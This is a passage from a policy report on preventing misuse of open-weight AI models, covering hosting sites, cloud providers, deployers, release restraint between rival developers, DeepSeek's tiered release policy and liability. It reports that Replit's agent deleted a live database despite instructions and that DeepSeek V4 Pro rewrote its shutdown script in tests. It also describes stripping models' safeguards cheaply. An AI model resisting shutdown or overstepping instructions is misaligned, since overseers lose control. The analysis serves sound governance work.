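| Hacking | Very little that lasts, because the knowledge overlaps with programming and defence | Worst-case tests before release, but not durable safeguards |
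| Sexual images | A model that has seen no sexual images, though users can retrain it with their own | Screening of training data, but no guarantee about variants |
| Scams | Almost nothing, because the task is ordinary writing | No lasting safeguard |

The case for a duty to filter training data is strongest in biology. Few people want to make a pathogen, suitable training text is hard to assemble, and a single success could kill a great many people, so even a partial barrier is valuable. But the largest filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* had about 1/400 as many parameters as Kimi K3. The trends in small models are encouraging, and a regulator could reasonably ask developers to start filtering now, though it could not yet tell them with any confidence how much protection filtering would provide.

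A test can show that a model's hacking ability is dangerous without giving the developer a way to fix it. A company whose model fails such a test can delay the release until defenders have time to prepare, offer the model only through a hosted service, or publish it anyway. It cannot currently publish the model with a safeguard that a capable attacker could not remove.

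## What hosting sites, cloud companies, deployers and users can do to prevent misuse

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies still decide how easily people can find a copy, whose machines run it and what it can do inside a product. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026) argues that whoever controls one of these decisions should be responsible for it. Buytaert founded Drupal, free software for running websites, and uses it as an example. If someone runs a fraudulent site on Drupal, the site's owner is responsible, not the Drupal project. But the project controls how it announces security flaws, so it owes site owners a fair chance to install the fix. Buytaert compares AI to driving, where drivers have a legal alcohol limit and, in many American states, a bar can be liable for serving someone visibly drunk.

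Buytaert's principle identifies who could act against misuse, but not whether acting would be worthwhile. It could also discourage companies from looking for misuse, because they can partly choose how much control they have. A hosting site that scans every upload knows more about its models than one that doesn't, so it might be held responsible for more. A rule based on the principle would have to take into account the control a company could reasonably have had.

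The Partnership on AI's map lists 15 measures and the actors mainly responsible for each. The original developer has a main role in 12, eight of which come before or at release. Companies that build products have a main role in six, and hosting sites in five. The map includes cloud companies as suppliers of computing but assigns them none of the 15 measures. That is a significant gap now that the strongest open models need dozens of accelerators.

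### Hosting sites and the companies that handle their payments

Hugging Face can delete a model, ban the person who uploaded it, leave it out of search results, or make people accept conditions before they download it. More than 18 million people share over 3 million models on the site, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026).

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the version's creator still offered other unrestricted models on the site a month later. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left similar ones.

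The hosting site's policy forbids models designed to break into systems, but a model without refusals will answer questions from novelists and burglars alike. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, says that it "turns a model into an answering machine". The site can easily enforce a rule against advertising a model for crime, but an uploader can get around it by changing the advertisement.

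Hugging Face has more control over its Spaces, small web applications that let people use a model in a browser, because its own machines can run them. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their outputs, and none checked the requests or pictures that users submitted. Seven of nine leading image-editing models removed the clothes from an AI-generated image of a woman when the researchers simply asked.

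The researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned only an error message, and collected 1,081 different requests in a week. About 73% were sexual, and most of those asked the tool to undress or sexualise someone in an uploaded picture. Roughly 50 requests concerned a minor. Fewer than 4% of requests involved a recognisable public figure, though the researchers could not tell how many of the other people were real. Because the tools never worked, some users may have reworded a request and sent it again, so the percentages may not describe ordinary use of the site.

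Hugging Face reportedly said that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across its platform. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), US Senator Maggie Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried. France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

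A site could test each tool instead of watching every request. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) explains that such a test has to check whether an explicit result still shows the person in the original picture, since some sexual images are consensual. A prototype that AI Forensics ran on Hugging Face in August automatically found Spaces that could make such images. At an assumed five cents per test, checking all 1.5 million Spaces once would cost $75,000. Hugging Face would have to repeat the tests because creators could change their tools afterwards. Even so, the prototype suggests that the company could do much more about the tools it hosts.

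Civitai, a site for sharing image models, restricted them only after it came under financial pressure. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined 221,304 items there and found that 33,804, or 15%, were for reproducing the likeness of a real person. Users could also offer payment for models and images they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found that 323 of these 4,847 offers were for depictions of real people. Some were for explicit images, which Civitai's rules prohibited. But users paid in a virtual currency they could buy with real money, so the site had a commercial reason to tolerate the trade.

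According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Civitai seemed to review a model before publication only if the uploader declared that it represented a real person or a minor. This check was weak because someone making abusive images had an obvious reason not to say so.

The model-hosting site Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. The same month it banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A payment company earns a small fee on each transaction and risks its reputation by serving a controversial site, so it loses little by dropping one. It can therefore regulate more strictly than the host, but it may also cut off lawful material, and it isn't accountable to voters. Its power is also limited,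 because a site can turn to cryptocurrency, as Civitai did, and people who share models for free don't need a payment company.

Hugging Face has mixed motives for policing uploads. Its executives have condemned sexual deepfakes as a "massively harmful practice", according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, and a scandal could drive away business customers. But reviewing uploads costs money and annoys the honest developers who make the site useful. Nvidia, which agreed to buy Hugging Face in 2026, can better afford reviewers. But it also sells more chips when more people run models, and most of the harm from a bad model would still fall on people outside the company.

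### Inference providers and cloud companies

An inference provider can detect and block misuse on its own machines. Hugging Face could have done this with the malicious software that Ukraine's computer emergency response team found in 2025.

A successful attack can cost as little as $42, as it did in AISI's tests, so providers earn little from attackers. But finding attackers among honest customers is expensive.

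Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are attackers. Its monitoring flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else, which comes to 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers. If a person reviews each case for $50, the provider spends about $54,500, or roughly $600 for each attacker it finds. Society gains far more than that if each attacker would have done $1 million of damage, but the provider receives almost none of the benefit. If the provider saves money by blocking every flagged account automatically, it will mostly block honest customers, including security teams like the one at Hugging Face in July.

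Providers can also lose customers by monitoring requests. Hospitals and law firms may prefer a provider that promises not to store their requests, but a provider that keeps no records will have trouble noticing an attack spread over several weeks.

Checking customers' identities helps only if the person using an account is the customer who was checked. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI's image models through Microsoft's cloud and sold that access to others. Microsoft revoked the access and obtained a court order to seize a website the group used. Those models were closed, but a cloud company can take the same steps to stop misuse of open models it serves.

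A cloud company has less power to prevent misuse when it only rents out the machines. It knows who pays, how many accelerators the customer uses and for how long, but it does not normally monitor what the customer's software is doing. Some clouds also sell confidential computing, which encrypts data even while a processor is working on it, so the company cannot read it. A hospital may want this to protect patient records, and an attacker could want it to hide misuse.

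In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. The rule would make it harder to rent machines anonymously, but cloud companies still would not know from it whether a verified customer was running a model to repair software or to attack it.

### Why the size of a model matters

How much cloud companies can do to prevent misuse depends on whether people need to rent their machines to run a model. The table compares Kimi K3 with Meta's much smaller Muse Glimmer. The calculations assume $30,000 to buy an accelerator, $2 an hour to rent one, $2,000 for a personal computer and $0.17 per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Actual prices vary.

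| | Kimi K3 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.8 trillion | 30 billion |
| Memory for the weights, at four bits each | 1,400 gigabytes | 15 gigabytes |
| Suitable hardware | 64 accelerators, Moonshot's recommended minimum | A personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory |
| Cost of buying it | $1.92 million for the accelerators alone | $2,000 |
| Cost of running it for a day | $3,072, if rented | About $0.40, for 100 watts of electricity |
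| Companies that could notice misuse | The inference provider or, to a lesser extent, the cloud company | None, if the user works offline |

Using 64 accelerators lets a provider serve many people quickly, but a single user could probably manage with fewer. Eighteen accelerators with 80 gigabytes each could hold K3's weights, and two more would leave some working memory. Renting 20 would cost $40 an hour, or $960 a day. A gang that expects to extort $1 million from a hospital can easily afford that. The gang's main obstacle is having to rent from a company that can ask who it is, refuse its business and keep records for the police.

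A patient user can run a large model without accelerators. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at Hugging Face, described a computer costing about $6,000 that ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from ordinary memory, producing six to eight tokens a second. K3 would need about twice as much memory. At seven tokens a second, a model takes more than 16 days to write ten million tokens. That would be too slow for many attacks on a large network, but fast enough to write a single malicious program.

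Better hardware and more efficient models also weaken providers' control. A small criminal group could buy the two Apple desktop computers needed to run Muse Spark Open, at an assumed $10,000 each, and never send a request to a provider.

Providers therefore have the most influence over misuse that needs the largest models, especially advanced hacking. They have almost no influence over scams or sexual images, because people can already run good enough models at home.

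### Deployers and the information they receive

A deployer decides what a model can do inside its product. As Buytaert explains, a model may write a command to delete a database, but the command runs only if the surrounding software has permission to carry it out. A deployer can give the model a copy of the data, require a person to approve deletions, limit how many actions the model takes, log each action and keep backups.

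In July 2025, the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to make no changes. Replit then separated development databases from live ones. The deletion was an accident, but the same separation would also limit the damage if an outsider tricked the agent into deleting data.

Replit had a strong commercial reason to act because its own customer had suffered the loss. Deployers have much less reason to add safeguards that protect strangers. The few Spaces that checked their images mostly used a free program that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion. Other creators could have used it too, so price does not explain why so few did. They may not have thought about misuse, or may have feared losing users.

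Even careful deployers need to know a model's flaws, and they usually rely on its model card, the document that accompanies it on a hosting site. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a card, and 75% of the cards contained safety-related information. That figure probably overstates how well developers document safety, because it comes from a keyword search, and even a vague warning about harmful content can contain a keyword. Popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation than less popular ones.

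Model cards do not reliably pass on safety information. Hugging Face's template makes the sections on risks optional, so each developer decides what to disclose. Many cards warn of harmful outputs without explaining how anyone tested for them or what made the safeguards fail. A developer who distills another model may copy its faults along with its skills, but Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose distillation in a standard way. When someone fine-tunes a model further, the original test results no longer describe the version a deployer downloads.

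Rules about use often don't reach users either. Only 21% of the cards referred to an acceptable use policy. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards don't mention it. About 61% of the models had permissive standard licences, which allow almost any use and so conflict with a separate list of prohibited uses. American courts have often declined to enforce terms that a user had no clear notice of, and a developer would seldom find out that someone who downloaded its model had breached them.

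Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that states which models a new model is based on, how the developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performed in tests. Hugging Face could require one with every upload at little expense. The card would help a company choosing a model for a hospital, but it would do little about malicious uploaders, who could lie or leave out important facts.

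### What users and victims can do

Hospitals, companies and individuals can install security updates, keep offline backups, limit what each account can reach and monitor their own systems, as Hugging Face did in July. These precautions work whether the attacker runs a model on a laptop or on rented accelerators, and nobody has to identify the attacker or the model first.

Organisations have a good reason to protect themselves because they bear much of the loss from an attack. But the people whose data they hold bear some of it too, so a hospital may spend less on security than its patients would want. It may also be unable to update old equipment without the manufacturer's help.

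People depicted in sexual images cannot protect themselves in this way, since anyone may already have their photographs. They can report abuse, but only after they find it. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The requirement covers images but not the models that make them, so a model can stay online after a victim has its images removed. If the model's page shows neither the victim's name nor face, the victim may never find the model.

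### Whether a ban on major platforms would reduce misuse

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the American government could effectively ban an open model that failed a safety test. People usually get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on clouds such as Amazon's, and American law can reach both. MacCarthy accepts that copies would still circulate illegally, but compares them to illegal guns and argues that a ban still protects the public.

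The comparison with guns is imperfect because nobody can copy a gun for free. MacCarthy's other examples, pirated films and child sexual abuse material, are closer. Laws against both have made them harder to find on mainstream sites but have not eliminated them.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions may move people to foreign providers and private machines, where no one can monitor them. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but it doesn't show how many would evade a ban on a particular model or whether more harm would result.

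When Civitai banned AI models of real people, it deleted at least 50,000 of them, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the copies names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up the originals. About nine in ten of the deleted models had not reappeared on Hugging Face when 404 Media looked, but users were still re-uploading them, and the missing ones may have been the least popular.

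Hugging Face could have blocked many of these uploads. The lookup site identified each model by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Hugging Face could have used a list of the deleted models' hashes to recognise exact copies, even if they had been renamed. An uploader could evade this check by changing a single number in the file, but that would take an extra step.

Removing a whole site may achieve less if its competitors stay open. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied deepfake activity on three other sites after these events. They estimated the expected level from activity in each site's other pornographic sections. Actual activity was at or above that level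 on all three sites, and the increases lasted.

This is good evidence that users moved, but it does not show that the total stayed the same, because the study did not subtract what disappeared with MrDeepfakes. On one site the increase had begun before the shutdown. The data end in September 2025, and platforms did not have to offer the Act's removal process until May 2026. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the three sites were removing deepfakes. Their study therefore measures what happened when one site closed and others carried on, whereas MacCarthy proposes a ban that would cover every major American platform.

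Such a ban would probably stop many casual users and few professional criminals. Suppose it prevents 95% of the harm from casual users and 5% of the harm from determined ones. If casual users cause a share c of all harm from the model, the ban reduces the total by

0.95c + 0.05(1 − c).

If casual users cause 90% of the harm, as they might with sexual images, total harm falls by 86%. If they cause 10%, as they might with advanced hacking, it falls by only 14%. So MacCarthy could be right about one kind of misuse and Gomes about another.

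The ban would also take the model away from honest users, and police would lose the records of any criminals who moved from an American inference provider to one abroad. Gomes suggests subsidising monitored cloud access to give more users a reason to stay where someone can audit them. This could suit a university that lacks accelerators, but it would not attract people whose main aim is to avoid monitoring.

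Gomes proposes building controls into new AI chips. Each chip would contain a secure component that keeps a signed record of large training runs, restricts the most capable models to approved machines and periodically checks in with an authority. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its functions. The component could prove how much computing a training run had used without revealing the model or the data.

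Gomes acknowledges that older chips would remain in use for years and that the scheme needs the cooperation of a few manufacturers, especially Nvidia and its chipmaker, TSMC. A more basic weakness is that some harmful training runs are too small to be recorded under any sensible threshold. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards with ten examples for less than $0.20. Measuring how much computation a chip does is also much easier than determining whether it is being used to attack a system or repair one. Controls in data-centre chips could strengthen oversight of models like Kimi K3, over which cloud companies already have some power, but they would not affect small models run on laptops.

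## Whether restraint works when rivals keep releasing

A developer can prevent some misuse by keeping a dangerous model's weights private, but a rival may soon publish a similar model and take the developer's customers. Zuckerberg objected to delaying American releases because of this worry.

### A dilemma for two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally capable models, and each must decide whether to publish the weights. The invented numbers below show how well each developer does, counting income, influence and any harm it has to pay for.

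| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B withholds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by withholding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and nothing by withholding. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both release and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both withheld.

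A penalty of 2 on any release leads both developers to withhold instead. If the rival withholds, releasing now brings 2, which is less than the 3 from withholding. If the rival releases, releasing brings −1, which is less than the 0 from withholding.

Now suppose A is American, B is Chinese, and the penalty comes from an American law that cannot be enforced against B. B still releases. A withholds, because it would get −1 by releasing and 0 by withholding, and B gets 4. Without the law, each would have got 1. A loses its customers because of the law, and the public is barely safer, because people can do most of the harm with one published model that they could do with two equally capable ones.

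The table includes only the developers' gains. When both release, users get two free models, and developers may prefer to withhold partly because they can then charge more. An agreement to withhold could therefore work like a price-fixing cartel. Such an agreement is worth having only if the harm it prevents is greater than what users lose.

Developers also face this choice repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose each withholds for as long as the other does, and both release everything after a breach. A developer that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, keeping the agreement pays when

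3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d),

which is true whenever d is at least one third. Most companies that expect to be in business next year should care about the future that much. Cheating would also be easy to detect, because a developer cannot publish weights in secret.

Cooperation is harder with more developers. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable systems with open weights. If each independently had a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all seven kept it would be only 48%. Punishing a developer that broke the agreement would also come too late to protect the public from the model it had released.

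Alibaba withheld the weights of its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model and offered it only through an API, probably for commercial reasons, since it runs a large cloud business. With Qwen 3.8 it went back to publishing the weights of its top models and, like Moonshot, asked outside inference providers for a share of their revenue, according to Webster. Pressure from rivals could explain the reversal, but Alibaba may instead have found a better way to earn money from published weights.

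Other companies have held back even though it slowed their own work. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Both companies were about half a year ahead of the best open models in hacking. A two-month pause would be much harder for a developer whose nearest rival is three weeks behind.

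### What a delay can buy

Withholding a model can be useful even if a similar one will appear in a few months, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems. The clearest example is Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected defenders before developing a less capable version for the public. Before announcing the model, Anthropic used it to find old flaws in widely used software, including the operating system OpenBSD.

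Suppose publishing a model would cause $30 million of extra damage in the first month and bring users $20 million of benefits every month. While the developer waits, defenders with private access repair enough flaws to cut the potential damage by 20% a month, to $24 million in the second month and $19.2 million in the third. Waiting two months prevents $54 million of damage and costs users $40 million of benefits, a net gain of $14 million. Waiting a third month would cost slightly more than it saved.

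If a rival publishes an equally capable model after one month, the net gain from waiting is still $10 million. The first weeks of a delay are worth the most because that is when the most flaws are unfixed. After the rival's release, waiting longer prevents almost no damage, and the developer keeps losing customers.

These gains depend on defenders having the model and using the time. If hospitals with old equipment cut the potential damage by only 2% a month, the damage would take about 21 months to fall below the benefits, and no developer can expect its rivals to wait that long. A short delay would also do little against a new pathogen, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software fixes.

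A developer that delays releasing its weights bears much of the loss and receives little of the benefit. It can reduce the loss by selling hosted access in the meantime, as Moonshot did for eleven days with Kimi K3. Hosting brings in some income and lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model before it releases the weights. The developer still loses users who want to run the model themselves, and they may not come back once they have built their software around a rival's weights.

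Governments can benefit from delay too. Webster reports that several Chinese experts expect American developers to encounter extraordinary new dangers first, because American models are more advanced. Officials in Beijing may therefore believe they will have time to block a Chinese release or require specific precautions. Waiting would work only if an American developer noticed the danger and told others.

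### DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models, including rules on when it would withhold weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account. DeepSeek reaffirmed that it would keep releasing open weights, for much the same reasons the signatories of the July letter gave. It also committed to assessing every model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

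Under the policy, DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing the weights, it must test the model without the hosted service's filters.

DeepSeek then assigns the model to one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models. It does this separately for each kind of risk, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model could therefore be in the lowest tier for biology and the highest for hacking.

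| Tier | The model's ability in one area of risk | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete its standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models used for comparison | Analyse the model against red lines, apply strict precautions that preferably still work after release, consider a staged release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
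| L3 | At least equal to the frontier models used for comparison | Show that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines, record that margin internally, and get the committee's approval |

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

The red lines come from version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. They take account of where people will use a model, who might threaten others with it and what it would enable them to do. The laboratory applied the same three-part analysis, from version 1.0, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The analysis helps explain why DeepSeek approves the two kinds of release separately. A model that can write attack code may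 be acceptable on a monitored service but cross a red line once a criminal gang can run it unobserved.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from its management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). But all the regular members work for the company that wants to release the model. DeepSeek relies on their judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders might therefore know that an L3 model passed but be unable to check why.

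The policy's status is also unclear. The document was gone from DeepSeek's website on 4 December, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which relied on copies saved by social media users. DeepSeek does not appear to have explained the removal or restored the document by 5 December. It may have been correcting an error, revising the rules or abandoning them. ChinaTechNews still described the policy as current after the document was gone.

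### What Concordia AI found

A week before it published the policy, DeepSeek accepted closer outside scrutiny than most open developers do. It paid Concordia AI to test the August version of V4 Pro for the same risks. The two agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not review, change or block the findings.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model was less capable than the best open-weight models in every area of risk. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting.

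The model's safeguards were much weaker without the hosted service's filters. When attackers adapted their prompts to get around the safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. In some tests, the model rewrote a script that was supposed to shut it down, in 40% of relevant cases without filters and 12% with them. It often seemed to recognise these tests as tests, so the percentages may not describe its behaviour elsewhere.

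Concordia AI tested V4 Pro only by sending it requests through an API. Its results therefore show what the model does without filters, but not how dangerous an attacker could make it by retraining the weights, which OpenAI tried to find out for gpt-oss. Concordia AI also helped write the red lines that DeepSeek later adopted, which is a good reason for others to test the model too. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had already called V4 Pro's safeguards brittle. It also reports that Tencent had two outside firms test its Hy4 model before release.

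These results would probably have put V4 Pro in tier L1 for every kind of risk. DeepSeek could then have published it after a standard evaluation, despite its weak safeguards. Allowing this makes sense if stronger open models are already available, because the marginal risk of releasing V4 Pro would then be small.

### How each release loosens the limits

DeepSeek's tiers depend on which models other companies have released. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best frontier model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Moonshot then releases an open model that scores 70, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and no longer needs approval, although it is just as dangerous.

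Releases of closed models have a similar effect. If Anthropic offers one that scores 90, a DeepSeek model that scores 85 moves from L3 to L2. The strictest tier may rarely apply as long as open models remain months behind closed ones.

If every open developer adopted these tiers, the one with the lowest standards would loosen the limits for the others. A cautious developer could wait for a rival to release first, then release a slightly weaker model with fewer checks. Repeated releases like this could take all of them well past the point where any of them would have agreed to stop.

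The red lines could prevent this because they do not move with each release. But DeepSeek has to analyse a model against them only if the model is in L2 or L3. If a rival had already published a model that crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could cross the same line and still be in L1. DeepSeek has promised to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which might alert the company but would not by itself stop the release. A simple fix would be to analyse every model against the red lines, whatever its tier.

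Despite this weakness, the policy suggests that developers facing competition still have some choice. Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce their advanced models' hacking abilities because of the risks of publishing weights, according to 观察者网. Three large Chinese developers have thus announced some restraint without an international agreement, though none has yet shown that it will give up an important release.

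### Who would have to cooperate

There are several ways to change the payoffs, and they require different parties to take part.

| Measure | Who would have to join | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared red lines | Every company able to publish a leading model, including Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Nvidia | Each could withhold a dangerous model without losing users to the others |
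| Tests agreed across countries | Government testers in the United States, Britain and China, and the developers | Governments would learn about foreign models before release, and developers would face one set of tests |
| A US–China agreement on release | Both governments, with power over their own developers | Washington would gain some influence over Chinese releases, and Beijing would get earlier warning of dangers that American developers find |
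| Chip controls | The United States and the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | They would have longer to prepare before Chinese developers caught up, though their companies would lose sales |

If developers shared red lines, their limits would not rise with every release. Chinese developers have a starting point, because Concordia AI helped write DeepSeek's red lines and the framework that Z.AI's staff worked on. The company with the best open model would give up the most by joining, since it would reach a red line first. Its weaker rivals would lose little at first and gain time to catch up, so their enthusiasm for an agreement would not prove that they would keep it later. The Chinese government could enforce the agreement on its own companies through the registration system for technology exports, but Meta would want to know that the government was doing so.

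Red lines also need common tests. The US government's CAISI committed to a set of tests before it examined DeepSeek V4. On some that DeepSeek had not reported, including a set of hacking challenges, V4 did worse than DeepSeek's own results suggested. Companies want high scores when they advertise their models, but a company trying to stay in L1 would want low scores on dangerous abilities. Testers would therefore have to choose the tests themselves and keep some of the questions secret. Governments may resist sharing their most useful questions, especially about pathogens, because the questions can reveal what those governments know. They could begin with hacking, since American and British testers have already examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities together.

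Only governments could make companies on both sides comply. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help defenders respond sooner after the first attack with a published model, but it would not prevent the model's release. To prevent release, each government would have to promise to delay its own companies' most dangerous models.

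China has some reasons to agree to restraint. Criminals and foreign adversaries could use a Chinese model against Chinese systems, and Webster notes that China could be blamed for a disaster traced to one, as it was over Covid. But China also benefits from release, because published models spread its technology and undercut American companies' prices. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found that state support had played a substantial part in the growth of Chinese open models but might not continue. Webster expects officials to restrict releases only when security risks that they cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Beijing might find such restrictions more attractive if the United States promised to drop plans for a ban on Chinese models, but it would have less reason to cooperate if American restrictions kept growing.

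The United States and its allies can impose chip controls without China's consent. If the controls lengthened Chinese open models' lag in hacking from six months to nine, defenders would have three more months to prepare for each new level of ability. But the controls may also encourage Chinese developers to publish their models' weights. As Webster points out, a company short of chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on other companies' machines.

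A temporary delay might be easier to agree on than a permanent ban on publishing models above a red line. Developers could agree to offer such models only as hosted services for the first two or three months and to give defenders in both countries early access. They could keep earning money during the delay, and everyone would see at once if one of them published early. A company that expected a rival to overtake it within those months would have the strongest reason to refuse. The agreement would mainly help against hacking, because software companies can repair many flaws in three months. It would do little about models that could help someone make a pathogen, because those models might still be too dangerous to publish afterward.

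## How liability, exemptions and mandatory tests change what each actor does

An agreement between rival developers works only if nearly all of them join, but a law can change the choices of any company subject to it. The effect depends on who the law covers and what it measures. A developer facing a new duty might test its models more carefully, publish fewer of them, or keep each one just under the size at which the duty begins.

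### Who can prevent harm cheaply, and who can pay for it

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. Suppose an online tool for making sexual images will do $1 million of harm. Its developer could prevent this for $300,000, and the site that hosts it could do so for $20,000. If the law makes either company pay for the harm, that company will prevent it, but prevention will cost $280,000 more if the developer is the one held liable.

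Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that companies providing access to models may be these least-cost avoiders, because they can see the accounts, payments and request patterns behind an attack. American regulators may also have more power over services than over files. Stout notes that a ban on a free model file under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The argument is convincing for hosted models. But when someone runs a copy at home, no company provides the access, and the easiest precaution may be one the developer could have taken before release.

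Liability also fails to deter harm when the liable party cannot pay, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. For example, a start-up with $2 million in assets might have a fine-tuned medical model with a 1% chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. A $200,000 test would remove the danger and prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year. But the start-up can lose only $2 million, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year and it skips the test. The same thing happens when a company can pay but victims are unlikely to find out that it was responsible.

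A large developer can most cheaply prevent the harms that have to be prevented before release, for example by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It can usually pay damages, but the victim's court can't force it to if it is in a country where that court has no power. A start-up that fine-tunes a model is best placed to test its own product, and victims can find it easily, but a large claim would bankrupt it. A hosting site can take down abusive tools at little cost, and the biggest sites can pay damages for their mistakes.

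Anonymous users could prevent harm at no expense by not attacking anyone. But they are the hardest to find and the least likely to have money to pay damages, so legislators place duties on other actors.

One remedy for a start-up that cannot pay damages is compulsory insurance. An insurer covering the whole $100 million would charge at least $1 million a year for the untested model and far less for a tested one, so the start-up would buy the test. But insurers set prices from past claims, and they have almost none for catastrophic misuse of AI. The other remedy is to require the precaution itself. Mandatory tests do this, which is the main argument for them.

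### Why victims struggle to prove their case

A hospital that sues an AI developer over a ransom attack must find out which model the attackers used. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that this is difficult when the attackers ran a private copy.

The hospital must then show that the model made a difference. If four equally good open models were available, the developer can reply that the gang would have used another one. All four developers could use this marginal-risk argument as a legal defence. California's supreme court faced a similar problem in 1980 over DES, a drug that many companies had made to the same formula. Women whose mothers had taken it could not identify the manufacturer, so the court let them claim from each company according to its share of the market. That approach would be harder to apply to AI models, because they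 are not identical and download totals are a poor guide to which ones criminals use.

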